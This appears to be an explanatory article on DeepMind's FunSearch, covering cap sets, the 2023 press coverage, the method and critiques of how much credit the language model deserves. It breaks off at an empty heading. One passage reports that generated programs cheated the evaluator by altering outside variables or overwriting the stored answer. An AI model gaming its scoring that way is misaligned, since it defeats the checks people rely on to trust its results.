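# DeepMind's FunSearch, the cap set problem and the 2023 claim of mathematical discovery

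## What is the cap set problem, and what did DeepMind announce about it?

The cap set problem is a question in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. The goal is to find how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions along every axis without any three of them lying on a line. On 14 December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and two outside academics announced that a search program called FunSearch had found larger collections of this kind than any previously known. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported the result in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), a paper in the journal *Nature*. FunSearch used a language model to write and rewrite small pieces of code, which is why the news spread well beyond mathematics. Nobody has faulted the collections themselves,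 but people disagreed about how much they mattered and how the company and the press described them.

### Cap sets

The cap set problem is easiest to understand through the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards shows symbols that vary in number, colour, shape and shading, with three possibilities for each feature. Three cards make a "set" if, for each feature, they are either all alike or all different. Players race to spot sets among the cards on the table, but sometimes there are none. At most 20 cards can be on the table without a set among them.

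If each feature is written as 0, 1 or 2, a card becomes a vector of four numbers. Three such numbers are all alike or all different exactly when their sum is a multiple of 3, as in 1+1+1 and 0+1+2 but not 0+0+1. So three cards make a set exactly when their vectors sum to zero modulo 3, meaning that the sum in every position is divisible by 3. As points in a grid, the three cards then lie on a line, if a line that leaves one edge can re-enter at the opposite edge. A **cap set** is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The dimension is the number of entries in each vector, so SET has dimension 4.

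In dimension 2, there are nine points in a three-by-three grid, and the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). To see why five is impossible, suppose five points did form a cap set. Each of the three rows could hold at most two of them, so one row would hold exactly one. Three other lines run through that point, and together they cover everything outside its row, including the remaining four points. One of those lines must then contain two of the four, which makes three on a line.

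### Two open questions

That argument does not scale. The table gives the largest cap sets known before FunSearch. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) lists the sizes up to dimension 7.

| Dimension | Vectors in all | Largest known cap set | Proved largest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | yes |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | yes |
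| 5 | 243 | 45 | yes |
| 6 | 729 | 112 | yes |
| 7 | 2,187 | 236 | no |
| 8 | 6,561 | 496 | no |

From dimension 7 onwards, only bounds on the maximum size are known. Karapetyan and Karapetyan (2026), in *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets*, cite computer proofs that no cap set can have more than 291 members in dimension 7 or more than 771 in dimension 8.

Mathematicians care more about the other question, which is how fast the largest size grows as the dimension $n$ increases. It grows roughly like $C^n$ for some fixed number $C$, the **growth constant** (the *Nature* paper calls it the capacity). Two bounds on $C$ are easy to prove. $C$ is at most 3 because there are only $3^n$ vectors altogether. It is at least 2 because the $2^n$ vectors that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set, since any three distinct ones differ at some position, and their entries there sum to 1 or 2.

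A single good cap set can raise the lower bound on $C$. Joining every vector of a cap set in one dimension to every vector of a cap set in another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, whose size is the product of the two. Tyrrell (2022) explains in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* that repeating this with copies of one cap set of $s$ vectors in dimension $n$ shows that $C$ is at least the $n$th root of $s$. The 112 vectors in dimension 6 give about 2.196 this way. The 496 vectors in dimension 8 give only about 2.172, so a record in one dimension need not improve the bound on $C$. The best bounds come from more intricate ways of combining small cap sets into cap sets in very high dimensions. Calderbank and Fishburn reached 2.2101 in 1994, and Yves Edel reached 2.2174 in 2004. Tyrrell's 2.2180, the record before FunSearch, comes from a cap set in 56,232 dimensions.

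The upper figure had stayed at 3 for more than twenty years, and mathematicians disagreed about whether it could be lowered. Ellenberg and Gijswijt (2016), in *On large subsets of $F_q^n$ with no three-term arithmetic progression*, lowered it to 2.756 with a proof of about three pages (published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2017). They showed that a cap set can have at most three times as many members as there are products of powers of $n$ variables with no exponent above 2 and total degree at most $2n/3$. With no limit on total degree, there are $3^n$ such products, but their average degree is $n$, so few have a total degree of $2n/3$ or less, and the number that do grows more slowly than $2.756^n$. Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, later co-wrote the FunSearch paper as one of its two authors from outside DeepMind.

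Before December 2023, the growth constant was known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756. Proving an upper bound requires an argument about every possible cap set, but a lower bound needs only one example, which is easy to check even when it was hard to find. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) states the claim about dimension 8 in its logical form, that some subset of the 6,561 vectors is a cap set with more than 496 members. Anyone with such a subset can check it by working out, for each pair of vectors, the one vector that would complete a line and confirming that it is not in the subset. For 512 vectors that means 130,816 pairs, a trivial job for a computer, so correctness was never part of the dispute. Holden has since matched FunSearch's set exactly to sets that a written proof shows to be cap sets.

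### The announcement of 14 December 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text or code that continues whatever text it is given. LLMs write fluent prose and working code, but they also produce confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and ran everything Codey produced through a separate checking program, which kept falsehoods out of the results.

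The *Nature* paper reported a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 and a lower bound of 2.2202 on the growth constant. Its abstract describes "new constructions of large cap sets going beyond the best-known ones", though Romera-Paredes and colleagues later acknowledge that their bound "is still far from the upper bound". In the company's less restrained blog post of the same day, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called the work "the first time a new discovery has been made" with LLMs on hard open problems in mathematics or science.

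Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research and a co-author of the paper, spoke to at least three outlets. He told *Nature*'s news section that nobody had previously shown that an LLM-based system could go beyond what mathematicians and computer scientists knew, and that this one was "more effective than anything else that exists today". *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a critical review by a computer scientist at New York University, quotes these remarks. Kohli told the *Guardian* that, as far as the company knew, this was the first time "a genuine, new scientific discovery has been made by a large language model", according to Al-Sibai's *DeepMind Says Its AI Solved a Math Problem*. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the result was "not in the training data". His colleague Alhussein Fawzi was more guarded, telling the same magazine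 that the team had hypotheses but did not know exactly why the method worked.

*Nature* headlined its news story "DeepMind AI outdoes human mathematicians on unsolved problem". *MIT Technology Review* first headlined its story "Google DeepMind used a large language model to solve an unsolvable math problem", then changed "unsolvable" to "unsolved". Slashdot repeated "unsolvable" on the first day in *Google DeepMind Uses LLM To Solve Unsolvable Math Problem*, and its readers objected. The magazine probably made the change between 16 December, when the blogger Willison (2023) quoted the original wording, and 18 December, when O'Toole (2023) noted the new wording in *Formal versus informal senses*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The article's web address kept "unsolvable", which helps to explain why both versions still circulate.

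By then, SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind creates generative AI model with fact checker* (2023) had also called the problem "unsolvable" in its headline, and IFLScience had told its readers that a chatbot had solved a problem that had stumped humans for decades. Al-Sibai's article in *Futurism* also wrongly said that DeepMind had built FunSearch on AlphaZero, its game-playing system. *MIT Technology Review* had written that about two earlier DeepMind programs, which it contrasted with FunSearch.

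The Next Web's *DeepMind's AI finds new solution to decades-old math puzzle* (2023) is the oddest case. Its headline also included "outsmarting humans", yet the article said the model had not solved the problem "once and for all", whatever other headlines might suggest. It also quoted the *Nature* paper as claiming "the first scientific discovery" made with an LLM. That sentence in the final paper omits "first" and says only that it is "possible to make a scientific discovery" this way. *Nature* first published an accelerated preview, so the wording may have changed in editing.

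### Four descriptions of one result

Much of the confusion comes from the word "solution". In optimisation, a solution is any candidate that obeys the rules, good or bad, so the old set of 496 vectors was also a solution. A specialist reads the blog post's phrase "new solutions for the cap set problem" as "new cap sets", but most other people will think it means the answer to the problem.

| Wording | Where it appeared | What it would take to be true |
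| --- | --- | --- |
| "new constructions of large cap sets" | the *Nature* paper | valid examples that beat the old records |
| "the first time a new discovery has been made" using LLMs | DeepMind's blog post | the same, and no earlier case |
| "outdoes human mathematicians" | *Nature*'s news headline | results that people working on the problem had not reached |
| "solve an unsolvable math problem" | *MIT Technology Review*'s first headline | an exact answer to a question that cannot have one |

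The paper's wording holds without qualification: 512 is more than 496, and 2.2202 is more than 2.2180.

The mathematics can confirm the blog post's claim that the discovery was "new", but whether it was the "first" depends on the history of language models. The post's phrase "using LLMs" applies to any project that involves an LLM. Kohli's phrase in the *Guardian*, "by a large language model", gives the model credit that also belongs to the search around it and to the people who set that search up.

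*Nature*'s headline is right about the lower bounds but leaves out the rest. FunSearch beat the best results people had achieved in dimension 8 and on the growth constant. But those people had used computers too (Tyrrell's bound depended on a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a list of logical constraints), and the FunSearch team included mathematicians. FunSearch contributed nothing on the upper bound, where the major advance of 2016 had come.

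The fourth description makes two errors. O'Toole objected to the first, because in logic "unsolvable" strictly means that no method can ever produce the answer. The cap set problem in any one dimension is solvable in principle, since there are finitely many subsets and a short program could try them all, though it would take absurdly long. The second error is "solve", because nobody solved the problem. A better lower bound only narrows the range in which the answer can lie, and on the growth constant FunSearch closed about 0.4 per cent of the gap between 2.2180 and 2.756. Three years later both questions are still open. In dimension 8 the answer lies between 512 and 771, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, puts the growth constant between 2.2292 and 2.7551. Changing "unsolvable" to "unsolved" in the headline corrected only the first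 error.

### Marcus's objection

The best-known complaint about the coverage came within days from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*. He called the paper "very clever" and worth reading, and its title accurate and free of hype. He objected to DeepMind's publicity department, which he said had "oversold" the work, and he doubted that FunSearch would be a major factor in curing cancer or making lighter batteries. A list of corrections and a recommendation of Davis's review followed.

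Two of the corrections concern the method, and the paper supports both. The LLM had a narrow, prescribed job inside a larger system, and people had to write code specific to each problem. Marcus also wrote that the solution "probably isn't all that general". If he meant the method, Romera-Paredes and colleagues partly agree. They say it works best where a program can quickly give candidates graded scores and where people can supply a framework with one part left to evolve, and they place theorem proving outside its scope. Those limits fit poorly with the blog post's talk of "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges".

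Marcus's other points are more mixed. He was right that nothing showed the problem was "unsolvable", though that was a magazine's word and does not appear in DeepMind's post. He was also right that this was not the biggest open problem in mathematics, but DeepMind had not said it was. AI had indeed helped mathematicians before, as when an automated theorem prover settled a well-known conjecture in algebra in the 1990s, but DeepMind had claimed a first only for language models. He thought the phrase "going beyond human knowledge" was a bit oversold. It is literally correct, since nobody had known of a cap set with 512 members in dimension 8, but it suggests a bigger advance than 16 extra vectors.

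Marcus quotes DeepMind as claiming to have "solved a notoriously hard challenge in computing", but the quotation is hard to trace. The blog post now has a heading that begins "Addressing a notoriously hard challenge", above the passage on bin packing, a separate problem about fitting items into containers. DeepMind has revised the page at least once, in December 2024, so the heading may have changed, or Marcus may have misquoted it. He also leaves the largest error uncorrected, which is the claim that the cap set problem was solved. His post says that DeepMind used AI "to help solve a math problem", and then objects that the LLM did not solve it on its own.

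He also drew too sharp a line between a sober paper and an excitable publicity department. Two of the paper's authors signed the blog post, and Kohli, who made the strongest claims to the press, also co-wrote the paper.

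## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets?

Codey wrote a million or more short functions that rank vectors. An ordinary program written by people then built a cap set from each ranking and counted its members. The researchers did not ask Codey to write out a cap set itself. Omar Fawzi (2026) of ENS Lyon, the paper's other author from outside DeepMind, explains in his talk slides, *FunSearch: Program Search Using LLMs*, that asking an LLM directly does not work and that "we do not trust it".

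### A greedy program with a gap in it

The program written by people is the **skeleton**. Codey supplies the **priority function**, which takes a vector and returns a number. The skeleton computes this number for all $3^n$ vectors and then builds the set greedily. It adds the vector with the highest number, rules out every vector that would complete a line with two vectors already in the set, and repeats until no vectors are left. If several vectors tie, it adds the one that comes first in dictionary order. An **evaluator** runs the code and records the size of the finished set as the function's score.

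Because the skeleton enforces the rule that no three points lie on a line, a bad priority function still produces a valid cap set, but a small one.

The priority function ranks every vector before the first one is chosen, so the ranking can't depend on which vectors are already in the set. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "very strange" and compare it to a chess engine that ranks every possible move in advance and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Yet it worked, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues got no better results when they let the function take the current set into account.

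The search started from a priority function that returns 0 for every vector. All vectors then tie, so the skeleton considers them in dictionary order and keeps exactly those without a 2. In dimension 2 the order is 00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22. The skeleton takes 00 and 01, which rule out 02. It then takes 10 and 11, which rule out 12. Similarly, 00 and 10 rule out 20, 01 and 11 rule out 21, and 00 and 11 rule out 22. The resulting set has four vectors, the most possible in dimension 2.

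The same thing happens in every dimension. Any vector that contains 2s lies on a line with two others, one made by changing every 2 to a 0 and the other by changing every 2 to a 1, because the three entries are all different where the original has a 2 and all the same elsewhere. Both of these vectors come earlier in dictionary order, and the skeleton has already added them, since the vectors without a 2 form a cap set and so nothing ruled them out. Together they rule out the original. In dimension 8 this leaves $2^8 = 256$ vectors, compared with the old record of 496 and FunSearch's 512.

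In dimension 3, the constant function gives 8 vectors, but one line of code can produce the largest cap set, which has 9. It assigns priority 1 to a vector if the third entry equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3, and priority 0 otherwise. Nine vectors get priority 1, one for each choice of the first two entries. No three of them lie on a line, so the skeleton selects all nine. FunSearch's function for dimension 9 also uses sums of squares modulo 3, taken over blocks of entries, and it matched the record at the time, 1,082 vectors.

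### From two functions to a third

The search around the skeleton is an evolutionary one that keeps a pool of candidates, makes variants of the best ones, scores them and repeats. In each round the system picks two priority functions from the pool and puts them into a prompt, naming the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2` and leaves the body empty for Codey to write. The numbering makes the prompt look like a series of revisions, so the natural continuation is another revision. The prompt contains very little about cap sets. Codey stays the same throughout the search, so any progress from one round to the next is in the pool.

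Each prompt yields four new functions. The evaluator discards any that crash, produce invalid output, run for more than 30 seconds or need more than two gigabytes of memory. The rest go into the pool with their scores.

Evaluators must be written carefully because generated programs can score points by cheating. The FunSearch co-author Alex Novikov recalls examples in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. Some programs altered variables outside the function, and one overwrote the stored answer in the computer's memory. Such tricks could not have produced a false cap set record, because anyone can check the 512 vectors without the evaluator.

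FunSearch keeps ten separate pools of functions, called islands, because a single pool tends to fill up with near-copies of one decent idea. Each island starts from the same constant function, and a new function joins the island that its two predecessors came from. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the top function from a randomly chosen surviving island.

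Within an island, a function has a better chance of entering a prompt if it is short and has a high score. The system groups functions with identical scores, and picks the group with score $s_i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ starts at 0.1, falls towards 0 as the island gains functions, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000. If the score is the size of a cap set in one dimension, a single extra vector makes a group at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. Each island therefore almost always picks the group with its current best score, so much of the variety has to come from having ten islands.

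Once the system has picked a group, it is more likely to choose the group's shorter functions. This favours regular sets, because a short function can't describe an irregular one. *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a later system of the same kind, puts the number of ways to choose 512 vectors in dimension 8 at about $10^{779}$. Almost all of those choices are irregular, so no short program describes them. The FunSearch team was betting that good cap sets are among the exceptions. Novikov says the team did not know beforehand whether even the best known cap sets had short descriptions.

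The published results took on the order of a million samples from Codey. A typical run used 15 samplers (processes that run the LLM) and about 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a two-day run of two million samples costs $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. Their estimate is for the search for admissible sets, described below, using the free model StarCoder instead of Codey.

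### 512 vectors in dimension 8

FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7 and beat the record in dimension 8 with a cap set of size 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. If each run cost $800 to $1,400, like the runs in the estimate, all 140 would have cost $112,000 to $196,000.

In 2025 Ellenberg and colleagues published a cheaper version of FunSearch for working mathematicians and tried it on the same problem. They ran each of seven newer models eight times, at $0.50 to $20 a run. Two small models from Mistral reached the best result, a set of 448 vectors, and the models' averages ranged from 348 to 390. These results are well above the 256 of the constant function and below the old record of 496. Longer runs did not help. With one of Google's Gemini models, a single $25 run reached 370, while the best of eight short runs costing $4 in total reached 379.

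These experiments are weak evidence about whether the original result was a fluke. Each short run used about two million tokens (fragments of words or code), whereas the original runs generated around a million whole functions. Even at the original success rate of one run in 35, there is about a one-in-five chance that all 56 runs would miss 512. Ellenberg and colleagues also warn that the training data of any model trained after December 2023 may have included the record-breaking program. No model scored 512, but such a score would have been hard to interpret for this reason.

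The skeleton rejects many vectors that the successful priority function ranks highly, so the function does not directly describe the cap set, and the researchers worked out a description themselves. They noticed that the first 128 vectors the skeleton accepted had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 vectors without zeros in dimension 8, so the set contained exactly half of them, and the researchers had to determine which half.

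The clue was in the function's code, which numbers the positions from 0 to 7 and checks whether the entries at positions 1 and 7 are equal, and likewise at 2 and 6 and at 3 and 5. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call each such match a reflection. Of the vectors with no zeros, the set contains exactly those with at least two reflections. The other 384 vectors in the set have at most one reflection, and their nonzero entries can occupy only certain combinations of positions. Those with five nonzero entries also meet a further condition on two of the pairs.

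This closely resembles the Hill cap, a 112-vector cap set in dimension 6 from 1973. Written the same way, the Hill cap consists of half of the 64 zero-free vectors, this time those with one or three reflections, and 80 vectors with three nonzero entries in ten permitted combinations of positions. In 2023 this was only a resemblance, but Holden has since derived from the Hill cap a set that matches FunSearch's after a linear change of coordinates.

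Holden splits each vector of the Hill cap into its first four entries and its last two. The cap stays the same if one reverses the signs of the last two entries (swapping 1 and 2), so opposite endings go with the same beginnings. There are nine possible endings, namely 00 and four opposite pairs. Holden replaces them with endings of length four:

- Beginnings that went with 00 now go with each of the eight endings that have a single nonzero entry. The Hill cap has 16 of these beginnings, which gives 128 vectors.
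- Beginnings that went with the first opposite pair now go with each of the eight endings whose only zero is in the first place, and so on for the other three pairs. There are 48 of these beginnings in all, which gives 384 vectors.

The new set has 512 vectors in dimension 8. Three different new endings can sum to zero only in patterns that the old endings already allowed, so a line in the new set would imply a line in the Hill cap, which has none.

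### Admissible sets

The 512-vector cap set did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, well below Tyrrell's 2.2180. To raise that bound, the team used FunSearch to search for a different kind of object, which mathematicians had already used to combine small cap sets into enormous ones.

An **admissible set** $\mathcal{A}(n,w)$ is a collection of vectors of length $n$ with entries 0, 1 and 2, each with exactly $w$ nonzero entries. No two vectors have their nonzero entries in the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one nonzero number. The vectors 120, 102 and 012 form an admissible set because their middle entries are 2, 0 and 1. The vectors 110, 101 and 011 fail the last condition because every position has one 0 and two 1s.

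The rule for using such a set goes back to Edel, and Tyrrell built on it. It needs three cap sets of the same dimension, $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The rule replaces every 0 in each admissible vector with a member of $A_0$, every 1 with a member of $A_1$ and every 2 with a member of $A_2$, in all possible ways. The resulting long vectors form a cap set if $A_0$ shares no member with the other two sets, no three members taken one from each set sum to zero, and no two members of $A_0$ sum to zero with a member of $A_1$ or $A_2$. Three long vectors built from different admissible vectors then cannot lie on a line, because their pieces at the special position cannot sum to zero. The basic sets have dimension 6. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are two versions of the Hill cap, with 112 vectors each, and $A_0$ has 12 vectors. For a given $n$ and $w$, a larger admissible set gives a better bound.

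An admissible set has the maximum size when it contains one vector for every choice of $w$ positions out of $n$, and $\mathcal{I}(n,w)$ denotes a set of this size. Such sets were already known for every $w$ at lengths up to 11. FunSearch used a similar greedy skeleton, again started from a constant function, and found an $\mathcal{I}(12,7)$ with 792 vectors in 3 of 5 runs. This set alone raised the lower bound on the growth constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

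### A symmetry in the code

The researchers then read the winning function. It loops through the twelve positions, but the only thing it uses about a position's number is the remainder after dividing by 4. It compares an entry only with the entries four and eight places earlier, wrapping round at the start. The positions therefore fall into four groups of three, such as 0, 4 and 8, and rotating the three entries within a group does not change the priority.

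To clarify this pattern, the researchers had FunSearch evolve the function further, with a tiny penalty for every high-ranking vector that the skeleton had to reject. They expected a function that described the set more tightly to be easier to understand. The new version was longer, but it showed the grouping more clearly.

A symmetric ranking need not produce a symmetric set, because the skeleton might take one vector and reject its rotated copy. The team checked and found that the set was symmetric, as were the full sets from the other two successful runs. Fewer than 1 per cent of all full $\mathcal{I}(12,7)$ sets have this symmetry, so I think this is the best evidence that searching for short programs steers FunSearch towards regular objects.

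Researchers then guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. The new skeleton treats each vector as a string of triples and, when it adds a vector to the set, also adds all its rotated copies. Only seven triples are needed (000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 and 222), because the others are either rotations of these or conflict with their own rotations. For length 24, this cuts the number of candidates from $3^{24}$, about 282 billion, to at most $7^8$, about 5.8 million.

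| Admissible set | Vectors found | Share of full size | Bound on the growth constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathcal{I}(12,7)$, no symmetry imposed | 792 | 100% | 2.2184 |
| $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$, symmetric | 3,003 | 100% | 2.2195 |
| $\mathcal{A}(21,15)$, symmetric | 43,596 | 80% | 2.2200 |
| $\mathcal{A}(24,17)$, symmetric | 237,984 | 69% | 2.2202 |

FunSearch found the full $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$ in 2 of 5 runs. This approach was far more reliable than the direct search in dimension 8. The team analysed five runs each for lengths 12, 15 and 24, and all 15 beat Tyrrell's bound, including those that did not find a full set.

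Partial sets like the last two are probably the only way to go much further. In *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters*, Pebody (2024) disproved Tyrrell's conjecture that full-size sets always exist. Beyond some length, full-size sets exist only when $w$ is at most 3 or at least $n-1$.

### The comparison with a SAT solver

Tyrrell had found admissible sets with a SAT solver, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested how far that method could go with CP-SAT, a leading solver. For each problem, they fixed ten yes-or-no variables in all 1,024 possible ways and ran a separate copy of the solver on each version for at least 50 hours. They repeated the test with extra constraints that Tyrrell had devised from smaller examples and what he called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork".

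| Method | $\mathcal{I}(9,5)$ | $\mathcal{I}(10,6)$ | $\mathcal{I}(11,7)$ | $\mathcal{I}(12,7)$ | $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT solver alone | found | no | no | no | no |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's constraints | found | found | found | no | no |
| FunSearch alone | found | found | found | found | no |
| FunSearch restricted to symmetric sets | found | found | found | found | found |

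FunSearch got further than the SAT solver both with and without human help. The comparison at $\mathcal{I}(12,7)$ is more convincing, because FunSearch succeeded there without any restriction, while the solver failed even with Tyrrell's. At $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$, FunSearch needed the symmetry restriction, and the researchers did not report giving it to the solver. Some of FunSearch's lead there may therefore come from the smaller search space, which the solver could also have used.

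## How much of the credit belongs to the language model?

To measure what each part of FunSearch contributed, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. They ran each version five times, always with the task of finding the full symmetric admissible set $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$, which has 3,003 vectors.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
| --- | --- | --- |
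| Complete system | nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One example | the prompt contained one earlier function instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population | a single island replaced the ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt contained only the starting function | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | Codey wrote code that listed all the vectors in order | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder | a free model with 15 billion parameters replaced Codey | 0 of 5 |
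| Random edits | hand-designed random changes replaced Codey | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If two of ten runs succeed and the version makes no difference, both successes will still fall among the complete system's five runs 22 per cent of the time. The sizes of the sets are better evidence. The complete system produced the largest sets on average, and the skeleton and the evolutionary search made the most difference. A single population still produced large sets.

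Without evolution, Codey got the same prompt every time, containing a function that returns 0, and none of the many functions it wrote gave a full set. It could reach one only through a long series of revisions stored in the pool.

Even the version without a skeleton relied on some human-written code. Codey had to write a program that put all the candidate vectors in order, but an ordinary greedy procedure then went down the list and skipped any vector that broke the rules. The test therefore understates how much the human-written code contributed. Figures for the best run, which Davis obtained from Pawan Kumar, a co-author of the paper, also suggest that this contribution was large. The starting function was 1,161 vectors short of a full set, so the skeleton had found 1,842 vectors, or 61 per cent, before Codey contributed any code. Codey then made up 60 per cent of the shortfall in its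 first 840 calls, but the last 75 vectors took more than 1.6 million calls.

All seven versions also had the benefit of the symmetry restriction, without which even the complete system never found the full set.

### Replacing the model

With StarCoder, FunSearch never found the full set, but the sets it did find were large enough to improve on Tyrrell's bound on the growth constant. FunSearch's success therefore didn't depend on Codey in particular.

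Romera-Paredes and colleagues used random edits in place of the language model to test whether FunSearch needed one. Each edit inserted a new line at a random place in the function, for example to add two variables or take a square root, and could also delete or alter existing operations. After more than 50 million programs, every run had levelled off at least 240 vectors short of a full set. The best run could therefore have reached up to 2,763 vectors, or 92 per cent of the set. The researchers admit that this was better than they had expected, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary search. But the edits were far slower than Codey. By Davis's reading of the paper's graph, they needed more than a million programs to come within 800 vectors of a full set, while Codey was within 468 after 840 calls.

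The test favoured the random edits in one respect, because the team designed them with FunSearch's best programs in view and tried to make those programs reachable. The team kept finding operations they had left out, and took this as a sign of how much work a language model saves. But the omissions also mean that Codey beat a rather limited competitor. The paper's list of operations includes arithmetic, array indexing and standard numerical functions, but no comparisons, branches or loops. Codey's function for the full $\mathcal{I}(15,10)$ is three loops full of comparisons. A richer set of edits might have got further, so the experiment shows that Codey was a much better source of variants than these random edits, but not whether only a language model could have done the job.

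### Davis's case against the model

The most thorough argument for giving the model little credit is Davis's January 2024 review. He describes FunSearch as a genetic algorithm in which the LLM is a subroutine that supplies mutations. People normally ask an LLM the question they want answered, but FunSearch only ever prompted it for another ranking function, a use Davis calls "off-the-charts weird".

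Davis imagines replacing Codey with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability, one that could state the growth constant and prove its answer. He argues that this AI would have no opportunity to use its ability, because the prompt never mentions cap sets or a greedy algorithm. He concludes that FunSearch's success indicates nothing about Codey's knowledge of mathematics or ability to reason.

But the prompt did mention cap sets. The published skeleton begins with the line "Finds large cap sets", and the starting function includes a description of what it returns, the priority for adding a vector to the cap set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that when the system turned the skeleton into a prompt, it deleted every other function that came before the priority function. This removed the code that builds the cap set and counts its members, but kept the opening line. At the start of a run,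 when the pool held only copies of the starting function, the prompt also included that function's description.

Those few words are enough to spoil the thought experiment. A superhuman mathematician could guess from them that some program adds vectors to a cap set in order of priority, and then write a function that returns 1 for each member of the largest possible cap set and 0 for every other vector. The skeleton would then build that set.

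Codey was not a superhuman mathematician, and Davis largely agrees with Romera-Paredes and colleagues about the model itself. They believe that it "does not use much context about the problem" and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. That is a much more modest description than "the creative core of FunSearch", their phrase earlier in the same paper. They could easily have tested their belief by deleting the descriptions and running the search again, but they report no such test.

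Another explanation they offer is that FunSearch favours short programs, and good solutions tend to have them. Davis replies that a program of about 40 lines could try every possible set and find the true maximum, so a search that favoured short programs ought to produce that one. His reply overlooks the evaluator's time limit, which such a program would far exceed. Part of the preference for short functions comes from the rule for choosing functions from the pool, which people wrote, so the language model does not deserve credit for that part.

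### Who found the symmetry?

Davis thought the most interesting part of the project was when a person read FunSearch's code and noticed a symmetry. He names that person as Jordan Ellenberg and gives him 99.99 per cent of the credit for the exchange. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write "we" throughout their account and name nobody. Davis gives no source for naming Ellenberg, though he corresponded with two of the authors and may have heard it from them. Until someone who was there gives an account, it is safer to credit the team.

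About 80 per cent of the improvement in the growth constant's lower bound came after the team noticed the symmetry. Even so, 99.99 per cent is too much credit to give humans, because the search kept finding the rare symmetric sets before anyone told it to look for them. Davis himself points out that people could spot the pattern only because FunSearch's output was readable code.

Davis also asked questions that the paper doesn't answer. He wanted to know whether Ellenberg, a leading expert on cap sets, brought the problem to DeepMind or DeepMind brought FunSearch to him, and which other problems the team tried. The paper reports results on four problems (cap sets, bin packing and two more in combinatorics and information theory) but doesn't list failures, so readers can't work out how often the method succeeds. Alhussein Fawzi told Davis that the team had first used reinforcement learning,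 which trains a system by rewarding good results, to search for the constructions directly, but it had not worked well on large problems.

Davis ended by calling FunSearch "one of the most niche and least promising" of the many ways of applying AI to mathematics.

### Brute force or creativity?

Philosophers have disagreed about what kind of achievement this was. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* classifies FunSearch as brute-force search, because it generates and tests far more candidates than any person could follow. On this view, computers were always likely to get results of this kind, since a single example is enough to establish them. The paper rejects the idea that Codey "understood" anything about cap sets, because its training data apparently had nothing to do with them or even with mathematics. That assumption is doubtful, because Google built Codey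 on PaLM 2, a general language model.

"Brute force" is also an odd name for a search that tried only a million or so functions, when dimension 8 has more than $10^{1975}$ sets of vectors. The paper acknowledges that FunSearch examined only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and it leaves open whether the success has an explanation or was luck.

Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, starts from the opposite premise. He thinks FunSearch's approach was probably creative, because brute force can't make progress on a problem this large, but he denies that the creativity was mathematical. He defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a field's expertise on a problem that the field values. His example is the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer only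 to check cases that their own mathematical argument had picked out. In FunSearch, Duede finds mathematics only in the evaluator. He concludes that the method displaces mathematical expertise, and he worries that this could make scientific work less valuable.

His argument fits the 512-vector cap set, the only result he discusses, better than it fits the others. Even there, he is wrong about which part of the program contains the mathematics. In the published code, the skeleton enforces the rule against lines, and the evaluator only counts vectors. The new bound on the growth constant depended on expertise throughout. The team started with a way of combining cap sets that mathematicians had developed over decades, and got most of the improvement by recognising a symmetry.

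### AlphaEvolve

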